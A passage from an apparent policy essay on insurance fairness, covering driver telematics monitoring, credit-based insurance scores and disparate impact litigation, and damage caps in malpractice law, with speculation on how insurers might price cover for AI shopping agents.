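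Some advocates make larger claims. The law professor Ben-Shahar, in *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology*, puts the reduction in fatal accidents at around 30% or more. He relies partly on a study by Imke Reimers and Benjamin Shiller, which found that fatal accidents fell by 4.61% when 9% of drivers enrolled. If participants accounted for the whole fall, their fatal accidents must have dropped by 51%. But Reimers and Shiller took the programmes' starting dates from public filings, and Jin and Vasserman report that the date for their insurer was up to four years too early in some states. The 51% is therefore much less reliable than the 30%, which comes from an insurer's own records. However, the 30% concerns liability claims, few of which involve a death.

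### What monitoring was worth

Jin and Vasserman also built a model of how drivers choose insurers and policies, and used it to compare the market with one in which nobody offered monitoring. These are the estimated changes, averaged over all drivers in the market, including those who refused:

| | Change per driver per year |
|---|---|
| Drivers | +$11.60 |
| The insurer that monitors | +$7.90 |
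| Its competitors | −$6.20 |
| **Total** | **+$13.30** |

Safer driving accounts for 64% of the total gain, because it prevented accidents. Without it, the gain would be $4.80. By contrast, separate premiums in the earlier example of 100 AI users moved money between people without preventing any accidents.

The average gain is small partly because few drivers took part. In the model, the average driver would accept monitoring only for an expected gain of at least $93. The average liability premium was $380 for six months, and the two discounts together came to about $44 in the first year. Participants could also expect fewer accidents and further discounts in later years, but for most people the total was not enough. The $93 reflects the bother of installing the device, the effort of driving more carefully and the loss of privacy, which cannot be separated using the data.

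Drivers with worse credit records, older cars and less education disliked monitoring slightly more, but a typical difference in any one of these changed the $93 by only about $2. The average income of a driver's ZIP code had no clear effect.

The insurer did not raise its prices for drivers who refused monitoring, mainly because state regulators opposed increases. According to the model, it would not have gained much from an increase. Even if it could have set any price, its most profitable surcharge on unmonitored drivers would have been 2.7%, or about $10 on a six-month premium, because a larger one would have sent too many to competitors. It would have done better to offer new participants a 22% discount.

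This result is reassuring for people who value their privacy, but it comes from a market where they could easily avoid monitoring. In the three states the model covers, no competitor had a monitoring programme until the second half of 2016. The model also keeps competitors' prices fixed even though they lose some of their safest customers. If they raised prices to make up for this, drivers who refused monitoring would pay more whichever insurer they chose.

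### Increases and discounts in Maryland

Monitoring had become more common by the time of the Maryland survey. At the end of 2023, the 16 insurers had 2.3 million policies in force and had enrolled 13% of them in telematics, up from 9% two years earlier. For programmes that could change the premium at renewal, the survey counted what happened to the telematics part of the price in 2023:

| Telematics part of the price | Policies | Share |
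|---|---|---|
| Went down | 82,170 | 31% |
| Went up | 62,233 | 24% |
| Did not change | 119,300 | 45% |

The figures show changes in one year, not total savings. They therefore can't support DeLong's conclusion that most drivers did not save money by enrolling, or the Maryland Insurance Administration's similar claim that a policyholder has a roughly 31% chance of a decrease due to enrolment. A driver who earned a 10% discount in 2021 and still had it in 2023 would count as "did not change". A driver whose discount shrank from 15% to 10% would count as an increase, despite still paying less than without the programme.

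The 45% is also too high because it includes people who enrolled in 2023 and did not renew until 2024. But the survey left out drivers who cancelled their policy or quit the programme during the year, and a bad score gives drivers a good reason to quit. The figures also do not show whose bills fell overall, since an insurer can raise its general rates by more than a driver's telematics discount. They do show that increases from telematics are common, since 43% of the policies whose telematics factor changed got a worse one. The survey did not collect data on income, so it does not show whether those drivers were poorer.

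### Is tracking good or bad for poor drivers?

Ben-Shahar argues that tracking lets careful drivers avoid being judged by cruder measures of risk. Insurers give discounts for being married, for example, although getting married does not immediately make someone a better driver. An insurer that can see how someone drives has less need to rely on marital status, education or credit score.

Ben-Shahar also argues that when everyone pays the same premium, poorer drivers subsidise richer ones, who drive more. Federal travel data show that drivers from households with incomes above $70,000 covered more than 30 miles a day, about twice as far as those from households with incomes below $10,000. He cites a simulation by Jason Bordoff and Pascal Noel in which charging by the mile saved almost two-thirds of households with insured cars an average of $496 a year. Households in the lower half of incomes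 gained on average, and the poorest group saved more than 6% of their income.

That is a strong case for charging by the mile but a weaker one for tracking, since an insurer can read an odometer without knowing when, where or how anyone drove. California allows insurers to use a device to verify mileage but bans them from using it to record location or driving behaviour.

DeLong accepts that telematics could in theory be fairer than pricing by job title or credit score, but notes that insurers tend to charge more for driving at night and for driving a lot. This could hurt people who have little choice about either. A hospital cleaner whose shift ends at 2 a.m. may drive perfectly and still get a worse score. If roads are more dangerous at that hour, the higher premium reflects a real risk, but the cleaner could avoid paying it only by finding another job.

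Old equipment can also keep people out of monitoring programmes. The insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied could not monitor pre-1995 models, and a programme that relies on an app excludes drivers whose phones cannot run it. These drivers may be careful but have no way to prove it to the insurer.

Whether a poor driver gains depends heavily on whether the insurer uses tracking instead of the old measures or on top of them. Suppose an insurer has a basic premium of $800 and adds 25% for poor credit. Two cleaners with poor credit both work nights. One lives near the hospital and gets a tracking factor of 0.9, while the other has a long commute and gets 1.2:

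| | Credit only | Credit and tracking | Tracking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner with a short commute | $1,000 | $900 | $720 |
| Cleaner with a long commute | $1,000 | $1,200 | $960 |

In the middle column, the second cleaner pays for both a bad credit record and a long drive home in the dark. In the last column, both cleaners pay less than they did originally. The real savings would probably be smaller, because the insurer might have to raise its basic premium to replace the income it had collected from people with poor credit.

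Boucher and Pigeon (2024), in *Balancing Risk Assessment and Social Fairness*, tested how far tracking can replace the old measures. They worked first with 100,000 synthetic policies modelled on a large Canadian insurer's records, then with the real records. Their models predicted claims from driving data and ordinary facts, such as the car's age, but left out five sensitive ones: the customer's age, sex, marital status, credit score and territory (where the customer lives). They then checked whether the models' errors varied with the omitted facts. If people with poor credit had no more claims than a model predicted, the insurer would not need their credit scores.

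Driving data largely replaced age, sex and marital status, though sex had mattered little anyway. On the synthetic policies it also seemed to replace much of the information in territory and some of that in credit score, but both remained much more useful on the real policies. This may be partly because braking and acceleration were only very weakly related to any of the sensitive facts, which makes a braking record a poor substitute for a credit score.

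Ben-Shahar's argument therefore works well for a careful young single man and less well for a careful driver with bad credit in an expensive area. Unless a law forbids it, an insurer has a commercial reason to keep using credit and territory alongside tracking, as in the middle column of the table. DeLong says insurers still price by facts unrelated to driving. But data from one Canadian insurer cannot settle the question for the US, and Boucher and Pigeon had no information on race. Neither they nor Jin and Vasserman break down results by customers' own incomes.

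Boucher and Pigeon found an unusually high proportion of risky drivers among the 10–15% of customers who chose telematics, whereas Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers joined. Both findings could be right. Boucher and Pigeon explain that insurance in Ontario is so expensive that people with high premiums, many of whom are young or have bad records, welcome any discount. Jin and Vasserman compared drivers whom the insurer already considered similar. A 19-year-old has more to gain from a discount than a 50-year-old, but among 19-year-olds, careful drivers have more to gain than reckless ones.

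### Privacy as part of the price

If people with high premiums are the most likely to volunteer for tracking, some of them are presumably giving up privacy because they need the money. A $93 discount is worth almost 0.5% of a $20,000 income but less than 0.05% of a $200,000 income, so if two people dislike tracking equally, the poorer one is more likely to accept it.

*Drivers sharing habits may cut bills* (Darmiento, 2026) reported in July on a California bill that would let insurers track speed, braking and other habits if the driver agrees. Carmen Balber of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that it would make people choose between privacy and affordable insurance. Her group also warned that excellent drivers who refuse tracking could pay more than bad drivers who accept it. Supporters replied that the bill bans the sale of the data and gives regulators access to the scoring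 algorithms.

Ben-Shahar thinks opponents exaggerate the problem because drivers must deliberately enrol and install the technology, which is much clearer consent than failing to switch off a phone setting. His point is fair, but a driver who legally must have insurance and can barely afford it is less free to refuse monitoring than one who can afford it easily.

Drivers' consent also matters less if insurers can get the data from someone else. Techdirt's *Auto Makers Are Selling Data On Your Driving Habits To Your Insurer* describes how carmakers sold access to drivers' records without properly informing them. The buyer was the data broker LexisNexis, which turned the records into risk scores for insurers. Many of the insurers in the Maryland survey keep telematics data for five to 25 years, and a few keep them indefinitely.

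### What an AI insurer could monitor

Some car insurers already measure how well a customer supervises software. The data they collect in Maryland include "forced autopilot disengagements", which happen in a Tesla when the driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention.

An insurer covering AI agents could record which accounts a user has let an agent use, whether there is a spending limit, how long the user looks at a basket before approving it, and how often they reject one. It could combine these into a score and adjust the premium at renewal. The user who bought $3,000 of tickets for the wrong month might then have paid a higher premium for approving the purchase after two seconds.

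Car insurers can justify such scores with crash records. Progressive found that drivers who brake hard more than eight times in 500 miles are 73% more likely to have an accident, according to Ben-Shahar. An AI insurer would first need to learn whether quick approvals lead to losses, and users could defeat that measure by leaving the basket open without reviewing it. Its scores would also become outdated sooner. In Jin and Vasserman's data, a driver's score continued to predict claims after monitoring ended, but an AI user's risk depends partly on the agent, which may change several times a year.

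The 30% reduction in claims may not carry over to AI. It suggests that people take more care when their premium depends on it, and users of an AI agent can do so by setting a spending limit or checking a shopping basket more closely. But a driver controls nearly everything a conventional car does, while an agent may make mistakes that the user could not catch, however closely they supervised it. Monitoring the agent itself might prevent more of those losses and would reveal less about the user.

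Privacy would probably be a bigger obstacle to monitoring AI agents than to monitoring drivers. A telematics device can reveal that someone visited a clinic, but an agent's log could include the email with the diagnosis. The company running the agent may already hold that log, so the user would be deciding whether to let an insurer see it.

The company might also refuse to share the log with other insurers, so a careful user couldn't take a good record elsewhere. But in one of Jin and Vasserman's simulations, forcing the car insurer to give its scores to competitors reduced the share of drivers monitored from 4.4% to 3.4% and roughly halved drivers' gain from better pricing, because the insurer had less reason to pay people to join.

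### When refusing becomes a bad sign

Lin distinguishes people who refuse to share their data because they value privacy for its own sake from those who want to hide that they are risky. An insurer that sees only the refusal cannot tell the two groups apart, so it charges them the same.

With the 100 AI users, refusing to share logs meant a $500 premium because all 80 low-risk users shared theirs to get the $100 rate. If some of them refuse alongside the 20 high-risk users, the actuarially fair premium for those who refuse is lower:

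| Low-risk users who refuse | Premium for everyone who refuses | What refusing costs a low-risk user |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $200 | $100 |
| 40 | $233 | $133 |
| 10 | $367 | $267 |

Each low-risk user who agrees to be monitored raises the premium for those who remain unmonitored, and poorer users would probably agree sooner. The few who still refused would pay a premium meant mostly for people whose monitoring would reveal high risk.

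In Jin and Vasserman's study of car insurance, so many safe drivers disliked monitoring that refusing it revealed little about a driver's risk. AI users who refuse to share their logs could be protected in the same way if many careful users also feel strongly about keeping theirs private. But if sharing were the default and most people never changed it, the few who did would stand out.

A ban on penalties would give only limited protection to customers who refuse monitoring. According to Consumer Watchdog, the California bill would stop insurers from directly penalising drivers who opt out but would allow discounts for those who opt in. Suppose the AI insurer follows the same rule, starting from the shared premium of $180. If 40 low-risk users share their logs and pay $100 while the other 60 still pay $180, the insurer collects $14,800 to cover expected losses of $18,000. It must make up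 the $3,200 shortfall, most likely by raising the basic premium, and the discount then works much like a surcharge on everyone who refused.

Porat (2026), in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Data Protection in the Age of Algorithms*, finds that a right to opt out of data collection could make society better off even though sellers would know less about their customers. In insurance, the effect would depend heavily on what companies could charge people who opted out. When one driver on a shared policy refuses tracking, most of the Maryland insurers give that driver a neutral score and average it with the other drivers' scores. If one partner in a couple earned a factor of 0.8 and the other refused tracking and got 1.0, they would pay 90% of the normal premium.

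## What credit scoring shows about prices that track poverty

Boucher and Pigeon found that driving data was a poor substitute for credit scores. Car and home insurers in most US states still set premiums partly by credit history, which records missed payments and heavy debts but not income. Missed payments and heavy debts are more common among people short of money. US insurers have priced this way since the mid-1990s, long enough for regulators and courts to examine who pays more and whether the reason is risk or poverty.

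### What the score measures

A credit-based insurance score is a number that summarises someone's credit history to predict their insurance claims. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study of car insurance that Congress ordered, lists the usual inputs, which include late payments, bankruptcies, how close the person is to their credit limits, recent applications for credit, and the length of the credit history.

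A lender's score uses the same records to predict whether a borrower will repay. An insurer's formula weighs them differently because it predicts how often a customer will claim and how much the claims will cost. The insurer may use the result to place the customer in a price tier or to adjust a premium it has already calculated.

The Texas Department of Insurance's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) found that credit score alone changed the price by 11% at one insurer and by 400% at another, though few customers paid the highest prices.

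### Do low scores predict claims?

The Texas Department of Insurance required six leading insurers to hand over data on about 2 million car and home policies, mostly from 2001. Customers with worse credit scores cost insurers more, but those customers were also younger on average, and young drivers have more accidents anyway. A second report therefore compared customers who were alike in other respects, including age, territory and driving record.

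The state's insurance commissioner reported to its political leaders that, even after these adjustments, the tenth of customers with the worst credit scores typically had 1.5 to 2 times the claims of the tenth with the best scores (Montemayor, 2005). For car liability insurance, the score was about as useful as territory or driving record.

The Federal Trade Commission reached a similar conclusion with data from five insurers that held 27% of the US car insurance market. After adjustment for other risk factors, the tenth of customers with the worst credit scores cost insurers 1.7 times as much for damage to other people's property as the tenth with the best scores. The customers with the worst scores had more claims, but their average claim was about the same size.

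These are differences between groups, and they are weak evidence about any one driver. In the worst-scoring tenth, there were about 12 collision claims a year per 100 cars, more than twice the rate in the best-scoring tenth. At least 88 of those cars had no collision claim, but their owners would all have paid for the group's higher risk.

Consumer groups attacked the federal study. Birny Birnbaum, a former insurance regulator, called it "simply advocacy for insurers" in a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007). The five companies had supplied the same data to an earlier study commissioned by insurance trade associations, so there was reason to worry that the data were selective. But the Federal Trade Commission also checked a separate database of claims and found a broadly similar pattern for the same year, though the pattern was much weaker for collision claims in the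 following six months. Texas reached the same main result with data that insurers had to provide, so selective data is unlikely to explain that result.

### Who has low scores?

If scores had nothing to do with race or income, 10% of every group would fall in the lowest-scoring tenth and 10% in the highest. The Federal Trade Commission found something quite different:

| Car insurance customers | In the lowest-scoring tenth | In the highest-scoring tenth |
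|---|---|---|
| Black customers | 26% | 3% |
| Hispanic customers | 19% | 5% |
| Customers in low-to-moderate-income neighbourhoods | 15% | 8% |

White and Asian customers were spread fairly evenly across the scores. Differences in age, sex and neighbourhood income explained only a small part of the racial gap.

The evidence on income is weaker because neither study had data on individual customers' incomes. The Federal Trade Commission used the median income of each customer's neighbourhood, and the Texas study used the median for each ZIP code. In about half of the Texas data sets, people from moderate-income areas were over-represented among the worse scores, while the other half showed very little pattern. These measures assign the same income to a cleaner and a surgeon who live in the same area, so they could easily miss much of the link between a person's own income and their score.

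To estimate the effect on prices, the Federal Trade Commission predicted each customer's claims with and without the score, and assumed that premiums would change in proportion to predicted claims. Using scores raised the average prediction by 10% for Black customers and 4.2% for Hispanic customers, and lowered it by 1.6% for white customers and 4.9% for Asian customers.

### Is the score a stand-in for income?

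Low scores can predict claims and also be more common among poor and minority customers. These would be the same finding only if the score were a proxy, predicting claims merely because it indicated who was poor or Black. In that case, an insurer that already knew a customer's income and race would learn nothing more from a low score.

The Federal Trade Commission tested this in two ways. It first found that people with lower scores generally cost more within every racial group and every band of neighbourhood income. It then added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model, and the increase due to scores fell from 10% to 8.9% for Black customers and from 4.2% to 3.5% for Hispanic customers. So the proxy effect accounted for about a ninth of the increase for Black customers and a sixth for Hispanic customers.

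Morris, Schwarcz and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Do Credit-Based Insurance Scores Proxy for Income in Predicting Auto Claim Risk?*, followed households that bought both car and home insurance from one US company. This gave them a second measure of income, the insured value of the home. With either measure, they found the score did not act as a proxy for income in a standard model of car claims. However, their sample left out people who could not afford to buy a home, the people for whom the question matters most.

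Montemayor had expected the opposite result. He suspected that credit scoring was a surrogate for an unlawful factor, but the Texas data changed his mind. He wrote that proof of his suspicion would have given him legal grounds to ban credit scoring.

The score may still partly measure financial hardship even if it is not a proxy for income, because households with the same income can have very different savings and debts. Suppose two drivers with $500 deductibles each reverse into a post and cause $900 of damage. The one with savings pays for the repair to keep a clean record, while the other claims the $400 from the insurer. Only the second now looks risky, although they drove equally badly. The Federal Trade Commission considered this explanation along with several others, including stress, higher mileage and a tendency to be careful with both money and cars.

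It could test one of them. If people with low scores have more accidents because they cannot afford repairs, credit should matter less for newer cars, which have had less time to wear out. The worst-scoring tenth cost 1.81 times as much as the best-scoring tenth among owners of the oldest cars, and 1.68 times as much among owners of the newest. Poor maintenance might therefore explain a little of the link, but not most of it.

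Nobody has settled why credit scores predict car insurance claims. An insurer can set an accurate price without knowing the cause, but customers need to know it to reduce their risk. Drivers who brake too hard can brake more gently, but paying off a credit card may not make them any less likely to crash.

### Credit and the cost of insuring a home

*Pricing Protection*, a working paper by Joshua Blonz, Benjamin Keys and colleagues, linked about 70 million home insurance policies to mortgage records and found that credit scores affected premiums about as much as natural disaster risk did. Homeowners with subprime scores paid roughly a quarter more than those with high scores.

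A homeowner cannot easily avoid this surcharge, because mortgage lenders require insurance. If the normal premium is $2,400, a 25% surcharge adds $600 a year, or 1.5% of a $40,000 income.

Location, like credit, could act as a proxy in home insurance. The Consumer Federation of America's *Redlined* (2026) raises the possibility that insurers are unintentionally bringing racial bias into their prices through location. It recommends that states require insurers to test their pricing models for unequal effects on communities. Such tests would need to separate location's link with race from its link with hail, fire and building costs, much as the Federal Trade Commission did for credit.

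### How a disparate impact claim works

Disparate impact law allows people to challenge a rule that burdens a protected group more, even if nobody intended to discriminate. For housing, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a three-step test in 2013. With credit-based home insurance, it would work like this:

1. The customers must show that credit pricing causes a protected group, such as Black homeowners, to pay more.
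2. The insurer must then show that it needs credit pricing to achieve a substantial and legitimate aim, such as matching premiums to expected claims.
3. The customers can still win by showing that another method would achieve that aim with a less discriminatory effect.

The studies of car insurance suggest that customers could pass the first step but that insurers would have a strong answer at the second, so the third would decide the case. The Federal Trade Commission tried to build a fairer score by adjusting for race and income, using only white customers' data, and giving less weight to facts that differed greatly between racial groups. None of these methods narrowed the racial gap while still predicting claims well. The Commission acknowledged that a better model might exist, and software has improved a great deal since 2007.

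### Four cases

The first major challenge to credit scoring was *DeHoyos v. Allstate* (2003), in which minority customers said Allstate's scores made them pay more for car and home insurance. Allstate relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 statute that stops general federal laws from interfering with state regulation of insurance. A federal appeals court let the case continue because Allstate had not shown that the claims would conflict with any state law. Allstate later settled, agreeing to change its scoring formula and make modest payments to some customers. No court decided whether the old formula was unlawful.

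The same defence succeeded in *Ojo v. Farmers*. Patrick Ojo, a Black homeowner in Texas, sued after his premium rose although he had made no insurance claims. The federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether state law allowed insurers to use race-neutral credit scoring that had a racially disparate impact, and in 2011 the Texas court answered that it did. Allowing his federal claim would have interfered with that permission, so Ojo lost without a trial on whether the scores were fair. A federal civil rights claim against an insurer can therefore depend on state insurance law.

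In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a case about where Texas supported low-income housing, the US Supreme Court confirmed by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act of 1968 permits disparate impact claims. But it said that plaintiffs must identify a policy that caused the statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists.

The ongoing case *Huskey v. State Farm* concerns claims handling rather than prices. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners in Illinois, allege that State Farm's fraud-detection software gives Black customers' claims extra scrutiny. Wynn and her white neighbour both filed claims after the same storm. Wynn says her claim took about three months longer than her neighbour's and involved at least 50 contacts with the company, according to *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023),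 a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois.

The plaintiffs also rely on a survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest. According to the survey, State Farm asked 64% of the Black customers for extra material, compared with 46% of the white customers. If the allegations are true, two people with the same policy and premium can need very different amounts of effort to make a claim, and comparing their premiums would not reveal the difference.

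The court dismissed parts of the case but allowed one Fair Housing Act claim to continue. It also rejected State Farm's McCarran-Ferguson defence for the time being. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, reports that the two sides were still exchanging evidence on 19 February 2026. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other customers, and nobody has proved that the software is biased. In 2024 a magistrate judge noted that the plaintiffs did not know whether any such tools existed and that State Farm did not seem entirely sure either.

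Claims handling may be easier to challenge than pricing. In *PCI v. HUD*, a separate case brought by insurers, Judge Pallmeyer (2024) distinguished pricing by risk from marketing, claims processing and payment, which do not involve actuarial decisions. State Farm would therefore need a different justification for its software than the one insurers give for credit scores.

### Why poverty and cars get less protection

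The Fair Housing Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but not poverty. In 1973 the US Supreme Court declined to give poor people special protection under the Constitution's equality clause. A poor homeowner who pays $600 more because of a low score has no disparate impact claim for being poor, though one who is Black might have a claim, but only by showing a racial disparity.

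Federal law also protects people from discrimination more readily in home insurance than in car insurance. A federal appeals court held in 1992 that the Fair Housing Act covers discrimination in home insurance, since people who cannot get insurance generally cannot get a mortgage. No similar federal statute covers access to a car. Customers can sue a car insurer under an 1866 civil rights law that guarantees equal rights to make contracts, but they must prove intentional discrimination. A pricing formula that uses credit history but not race is rarely enough to prove intent.

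The federal government has been narrowing disparate impact law further. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

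HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact rules, including the three-step test, and leave the matter to the courts. The repeal was still only a proposal in late April, according to *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026). Repeal would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so homeowners could still sue, but there would be no federal rule on how judges should weigh the evidence.

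### What states have done

California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let insurers use credit to set car insurance prices, and California, Maryland and Massachusetts don't let them use it for home insurance prices. Many other states follow a model law that lets insurers use credit, but not as the only reason to refuse a customer or raise a premium. Insurers can easily meet that condition because they already use many other facts.

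Colorado regulates results instead of banning particular data. A 2021 statute bars insurers from using outside consumer data, including credit scores, or algorithms that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. Income is not one of the protected characteristics here either. A disparity can be lawful if the data's reasonable connection to insurance costs accounts for all of it. The first detailed rules applied to life insurers in 2023, and since October 2025 similar rules have required car and health insurers to look for and correct unfair discrimination.

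### Who pays more after a ban?

A ban on credit scoring takes money from customers with good credit as well as giving it to those with poor credit. In the Federal Trade Commission's model, using scores lowered predicted costs for 59% of customers and raised them for 41%. The median decrease was 13%, and the median increase was 16%. If premiums followed and a ban exactly reversed these changes, a typical customer in each group would see this:

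| | Without scores | With scores | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 59% who gain from scoring | $1,000 | $870 | +$130 |
| The 41% who lose from scoring | $1,000 | $1,160 | −$160 |

The ban would cut Black customers' average premium by about 9%, but about 36% of Black customers and 47% of Hispanic customers would pay more. Montemayor similarly warned that charging everyone the same price regardless of risk would hurt Texans of all races, especially low-risk people on low or moderate incomes. For example, a ban would take away the discount of a bus driver who has kept every bill paid on $35,000 a year and remove the surcharge for a surgeon with a gambling debt.

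Washington State's insurance commissioner, Mike Kreidler, temporarily banned credit scoring for car, home and renters' insurance in 2021. Blonz and colleagues found that the ban considerably weakened the link between credit scores and home insurance premiums, as intended. Premiums fell for many customers with poor credit and rose for many with good credit, including retired people, so those who paid for the change were not necessarily rich. Courts struck down the commissioner's rules, the last of them in August 2022.

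A ban could also affect how many people have insurance. The Federal Trade Commission compared four states that did not allow scoring with most other states between 1996 and 2003. It used claims for accidents caused by uninsured drivers as a rough sign of how many people drove without insurance. Relative to ordinary injury claims, these claims rose where insurers could use scores and fell slightly where they could not. This fits the idea that higher premiums push some people out of insurance, and that third parties then bear part of the cost. But most of the change came before scoring had affected many premiums, so something else may have caused it.

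The same comparison showed no sign that bans made insurers refuse more customers. Drivers whom ordinary insurers turn away have to use the residual market, and the share of drivers in that market changed in nearly the same way over time in both groups of states.

### Proxies for income in AI cover

An insurer selling AI cover to individuals would not need credit scores to charge poorer people more. The company running the agent already holds other data that might both predict losses and track income:

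| Data | Possible link to losses | Possible link to income | A more direct measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Old phones may not run the newest models | Poorer users replace phones less often | Which model the agent uses |
| Subscription plan | Cheaper plans may have weaker models | Poorer users may choose cheaper plans | The agent's error rate on similar tasks |
| Language | Agents may make more mistakes in some languages | Some language groups have lower incomes | Test results in that language |
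| Payment history | Users short of money may claim for smaller losses | Late payments often reflect low savings | Spending limits and account permissions |

Poorer people would still pay more under some of the direct measures. If an agent works badly in Haitian Creole, a premium based on its accurate error rate will be as high as one based on the user's language. But the error rate shows that the fault lies with the agent, which the developer can fix.

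The Federal Trade Commission's test for proxies would work here too, provided that the insurer knew some users' incomes. Suppose an AI insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 500 are poor. Of the poor customers, 400 have old phones, compared with 100 of the better-off. An accident costs $10,000, and the insurer sets actuarially fair premiums by phone alone. The figures are invented:

| Customers | Accident risk if the phone matters | Premium | Accident risk if only income matters | Premium |
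|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 poor, old phone | 3% | $300 | 3% | $260 |
| 100 poor, new phone | 1% | $100 | 3% | $140 |
| 100 better-off, old phone | 3% | $300 | 1% | $260 |
| 400 better-off, new phone | 1% | $100 | 1% | $140 |

If only income matters, perhaps because poorer users have less time to check purchases, the phone is merely a proxy for income. Within each income group, old phones are no riskier than new ones, so the test would detect the proxy. If the phone itself matters, the test finds no proxy and every premium matches the customer's risk. But the poor still pay $260 on average and the better-off $140, a wider gap than in the proxy case, where the averages are $236 and $164.

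A regulator that bans only proxies would therefore allow the pricing that charges poor people more in this example. To protect poorer users, it would have to reject some accurate prices, and other customers would then pay the difference. Without a record of claims, an AI insurer could not yet show that its prices were accurate.

In the Federal Trade Commission's data, adding credit scores to the model also raised predicted risk by 6% for customers whose credit file could not be found. An AI insurer might likewise charge more to someone who has never had a paid subscription, even though it knows nothing else about them.

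Existing law would offer these users little help. The Fair Housing Act would not normally apply to a policy that refunds an agent's mistaken purchases, although it might if insurers sold the cover as part of home insurance. Colorado's statute could restrict the use of language in pricing, because language has the clearest link to a protected characteristic, in this case national origin. Someone who pays more because of an old phone or a late subscription payment would have to show that the pricing rule falls more heavily on a protected group, not just that they are poor.

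## What tort reform shows about limits on compensation

People who pay too much for insurance, or cannot get it, may still be able to sue after an accident. The value of that right depends partly on statutes that limit damages or make suing harder. People usually call these statutes tort reform, because tort law covers negligence and other civil wrongs. US states have passed them in waves since the 1970s, and several waves followed sharp rises in doctors' insurance premiums. Most of the evidence therefore comes from medical malpractice, or negligent care by doctors and hospitals.

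### What the statutes changed

Economic damages repay financial losses, such as hospital bills and missed wages. Non-economic damages compensate for harms such as pain, disfigurement and grief, which have no market price. California's Medical Injury Compensation Reform Act of 1975 (MICRA) capped non-economic damages in malpractice cases at $250,000 but did not limit economic damages. The cap did not change until 2023, while prices rose more than fivefold. In 2026 it is $470,000 for injuries and $650,000 for deaths, and it will reach $750,000 and $1 million in 2033.

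Many states copied California. *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System* (Shepherd, 2014) reports that 30 states had capped non-economic damages in malpractice cases, mostly at $250,000 to $450,000, and that ten had capped total damages.

Forty-one states, including many of those with caps, had restricted joint and several liability, the rule that lets an injured person collect the whole judgment from any one of the parties responsible. The homeowner whose deck collapsed could collect everything from the chatbot's developer only where that rule still applies. In 38 states, courts can consider what health insurance or another source has already paid and may subtract it from the award. That reform probably doesn't affect uninsured people, because it reduces awards only for those who have such cover.

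### One injury, two incomes

Imagine that a hospital's software misreads two patients' scans, the doctor relies on it, and both patients end up with the same permanent, painful injury. Each has $40,000 in medical bills and misses two years of work. One is a cleaner who earns $30,000 a year and the other an engineer who earns $150,000. A jury values each patient's pain at $600,000, and the state has a $250,000 cap:

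| | Cleaner | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Lost wages | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Non-economic damages | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| **Full award** | **$700,000** | **$940,000** |
| **Award under the cap** | **$350,000** | **$590,000** |
| Share of the award that remains | 50% | 63% |

The cap reduces each award by $350,000. That is almost 12 years' pay for the cleaner and a little over two for the engineer, so the cap is regressive even though it applies to their pain in the same way. The engineer's award was already larger without a cap, which is a separate problem.

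### Why a lawyer turns a case down

Few injured people can pay a lawyer by the hour. Most malpractice lawyers in the US work for a contingency fee, typically 33% to 40% of what the client recovers. The lawyer also pays for expert witnesses and other expenses, and gets that money back only if the client wins. The lawyers Shepherd surveyed put average expenses at about $97,000 for a case that ended in a jury verdict for the patient.

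Suppose a lawyer charges a third, expects to spend $100,000 on expenses, and gives either patient a 50% chance of winning:

| | Cleaner, no cap | Cleaner, cap | Engineer, no cap | Engineer, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee if the patient wins | $233,000 | $117,000 | $313,000 | $197,000 |
| Expected fee | $117,000 | $58,000 | $157,000 | $98,000 |
| Expected loss on expenses | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
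| **Left to pay for the lawyer's time** | **$67,000** | **$8,000** | **$107,000** | **$48,000** |

If the case would take $40,000 worth of a lawyer's time, the engineer can find a lawyer with or without the cap, but the cleaner can find one only without it. The cap halves the cleaner's award, and the lawyer's share of what remains is too small to cover that time, so the cleaner bears the whole $700,000 loss.

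MICRA also limited the lawyer's fee, using a sliding scale that California replaced in 2023. The scale ran from 40% of the first $50,000 down to 15% of anything above $600,000. On the cleaner's capped award, the fee would have been about $99,000. The lawyer's expected fee would then be slightly less than the expected loss on expenses, leaving nothing to pay for the work. A fee limit leaves more money for clients who have a lawyer but makes it harder for others to find one.

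### California's verdicts

In *Are Damages Caps Regressive?* (2004), David Studdert, Tony Yang and Michelle Mello analysed 152 California verdicts from 1985 to 2002, with two doctors scoring the severity of each injury, according to Public Citizen's *The Inequitable Impact Of Non-Economic Damage Caps*. They used "regressive" to mean harder on the badly injured, and did not measure income. The cap took about seven times as many dollars from awards for grave injuries as from awards for minor ones. The largest percentage cuts were to awards for injuries that mainly involved pain or disfigurement. The researchers preferred a sliding scale to a flat cap, according to Insurance Journal's *Flat Caps on Damages Unfair, Says Harvard Study* (2004).

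*Changing the Medical Malpractice Dispute Process* (Pace, Golinelli and Zakaras, 2004) examined 257 California trials that patients won between 1995 and 1999. Judges applied MICRA's cap in 45% of them, and the law reduced what defendants owed by 30% overall. Patients took home only 15% less, because lawyers' fees fell by 60%.

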